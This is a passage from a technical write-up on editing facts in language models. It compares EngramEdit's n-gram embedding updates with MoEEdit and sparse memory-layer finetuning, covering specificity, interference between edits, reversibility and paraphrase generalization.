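| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

EngramEdit lost 1.6 points of specificity, compared with 23.3 for MoEEdit. Simply training the subject's n-grams preserved other answers just as well, so the protection comes mostly from where the edit is made. EngramEdit's more complex calculation mainly helps with reworded prompts.

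### Damage from shared n-grams

Most of the remaining damage was to questions that shared n-grams with the edits. Of 17,534 answers about neighbours that were right before the edits, 567 became wrong, and 92% of these used at least one updated embedding. Calculated from Cai and colleagues' numbers, roughly 30% of the answers that used an updated embedding became wrong, compared with 0.28% of the others.

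Edits could also interfere with each other. After 5,000 edits, only 285 of the 22,778 updated n-grams, or 1.25%, belonged to more than one edited fact. The 433 facts that shared these n-grams accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their original prompt. Edits failed for 11% of the facts that shared an n-gram and about 0.02% of the rest. When two facts need different changes to exactly the same n-grams, no update can satisfy both.

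This sharing involves phrases, not hash collisions. EngramEdit treats every n-gram as having its own embedding. It stores each update outside the hashed tables under the exact token sequence, and the model adds the update whenever that sequence occurs. Updates to two n-grams therefore can't interfere with each other, even if the n-grams share a row in the original tables.

Only one method in the comparison wrote to the real hashed tables, and its specificity was just 66.6%. But it changed the n-grams at every position in the prompt, including common phrases that occur in many other questions, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from collisions. Writing to the tables only at the subject's last token would separate these two causes.

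Separate storage also makes edits easy to undo. Cai and colleagues took 5,850 prompts on which edits had succeeded and, for each, disabled the roughly five updates that stored the edited fact. The model preferred the old answer again on 89% of the prompts. Disabling the same number of other updates reversed none. Holmov and colleagues also recovered many old answers after edits to MLP weights, but they had to train a mask first.

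### The price of a fixed address

The clearest drawback of looking up entries by exact words is that an edit may miss a rewording. Without the four generated rewordings, EngramEdit's generalization falls from 97.0% to 75.0%. Even with them, about 2% of the test paraphrases activated none of the fact's updated n-grams, and these accounted for half of the remaining failures.

Cai and colleagues also varied the lengths of the n-grams that EngramEdit could change.

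| Lengths changed | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 tokens | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| 2 tokens | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| 1 to 4 tokens | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |

Changing the embeddings of longer n-grams does less damage to other facts, but the change fails to carry over to more rewordings of the edited fact. Changing the embeddings of single tokens does the most damage, because single tokens occur in so many other texts.

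An edit also takes effect only when the name appears in the text. In one example from a benchmark called MQuAKE, one edit makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom, and another makes Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state. The question is who leads the country of which Santos is a citizen. With EngramEdit, the model answered such two-fact questions correctly 9.5% of the time when it answered directly and 36.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. The next best method reached 12.6% with written reasoning. Cai and colleagues attribute EngramEdit's improvement to the intermediate names in the written reasoning, which activate the updated embeddings.

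Different facts about one subject still share an address because the n-grams end with the subject's name. An edit to the Space Needle's city therefore also changes what the memory returns for questions about its height. As with ROME, CounterFact's specificity score doesn't detect this.

EngramEdit's advantage in preserving other answers also depends on the benchmark. After 2,000 edits on zsRE, 5.3% of the answers to unrelated questions had gone from right to wrong with EngramEdit, compared with 2.3% with MoEEdit. But MoEEdit's efficacy was lower, at 85.1% versus 97.3%.

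### Memory layers that learn their addresses

A memory layer learns its addresses, so its lookups don't depend on exact words. It replaces an MLP layer with a large pool of slots, each with a key vector and a value vector. For each token, the layer computes a query from the token's current vector, finds the slots whose keys best match the query, and returns a weighted sum of their values. Similar queries tend to select the same slots, as in locality-sensitive hashing.

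In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a layer can learn new facts without losing old ones. They took a 1.3-billion-parameter model and replaced one of its 22 MLP layers with a pool of a million slots, from which four heads each select 32 per token. They then taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one after another, using paraphrases of each.

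At each training step, they updated only the 500 slots that were most specific to the new fact. The score for slot $i$ was

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the new examples used the slot, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and $B_i$ is the subset of those batches that used the slot. A slot scores highly if the new fact uses it often and ordinary text seldom does.

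The test for forgetting was NaturalQuestions, a set of questions unrelated to the new facts. The model's score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates to the memory layer. With sparse updates, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other methods. The methods used different training algorithms, but sparse updates also caused less forgetting when all of them used the same one.

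Separate slots alone did not prevent forgetting. Updating every slot that the new examples used caused more forgetting than updating only some of them, without teaching the model noticeably more. Some slots apparently serve general purposes, such as predicting grammar, so changing them affects the model's predictions on many other texts. EngramEdit's penalty on frequent n-grams addresses the same problem.

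In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three MLP layers in an existing Qwen2.5 model (about 500 million parameters) with memory layers, then retrained the new parts on general conversations. Sparse updates again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the best rule for choosing slots differed between tasks.

### What this implies about ordinary MLP layers

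Separate addresses seem to help more with editing than with storing rare facts compactly. Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, one with all its spare capacity in experts and one with 5.7 billion parameters in Engram. The Engram model scored 19.4 on PopQA and the other scored 19.2. On TriviaQA, the scores were 50.7 and 48.8. The difference was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, where the Engram model scored 55.9 and the other scored 50.9.

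Cheng and colleagues think that Engram helps with reasoning because the early layers no longer have to assemble names and stock phrases. An ordinary model can take about six layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. In the Engram model, the vectors at layer 5 were most like those at about layer 12 of the comparison model. This fits the part of the "hash and lookup" hypothesis in which early layers turn a name of several tokens into a single address. But it doesn't show that the early layers do this by hashing, because two models can produce similar vectors in different ways.

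The edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite allow the most direct comparison of the two kinds of storage because they change the same facts in the same model. MoEEdit and simple training of the subject's n-grams were equally effective and generalized similarly, but the n-gram training preserved far more of the other answers. Since both methods were equally effective, failed edits don't explain this difference. However, the n-gram method also had extra storage for its updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of addressing.

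Still, the result shows that a model can store 2,000 new facts with little harm to its answers about similar subjects if each change stays inactive until the right words appear. An ordinary MLP layer can't keep changes inactive this way, so each change partly affects every key that overlaps with the edited one.
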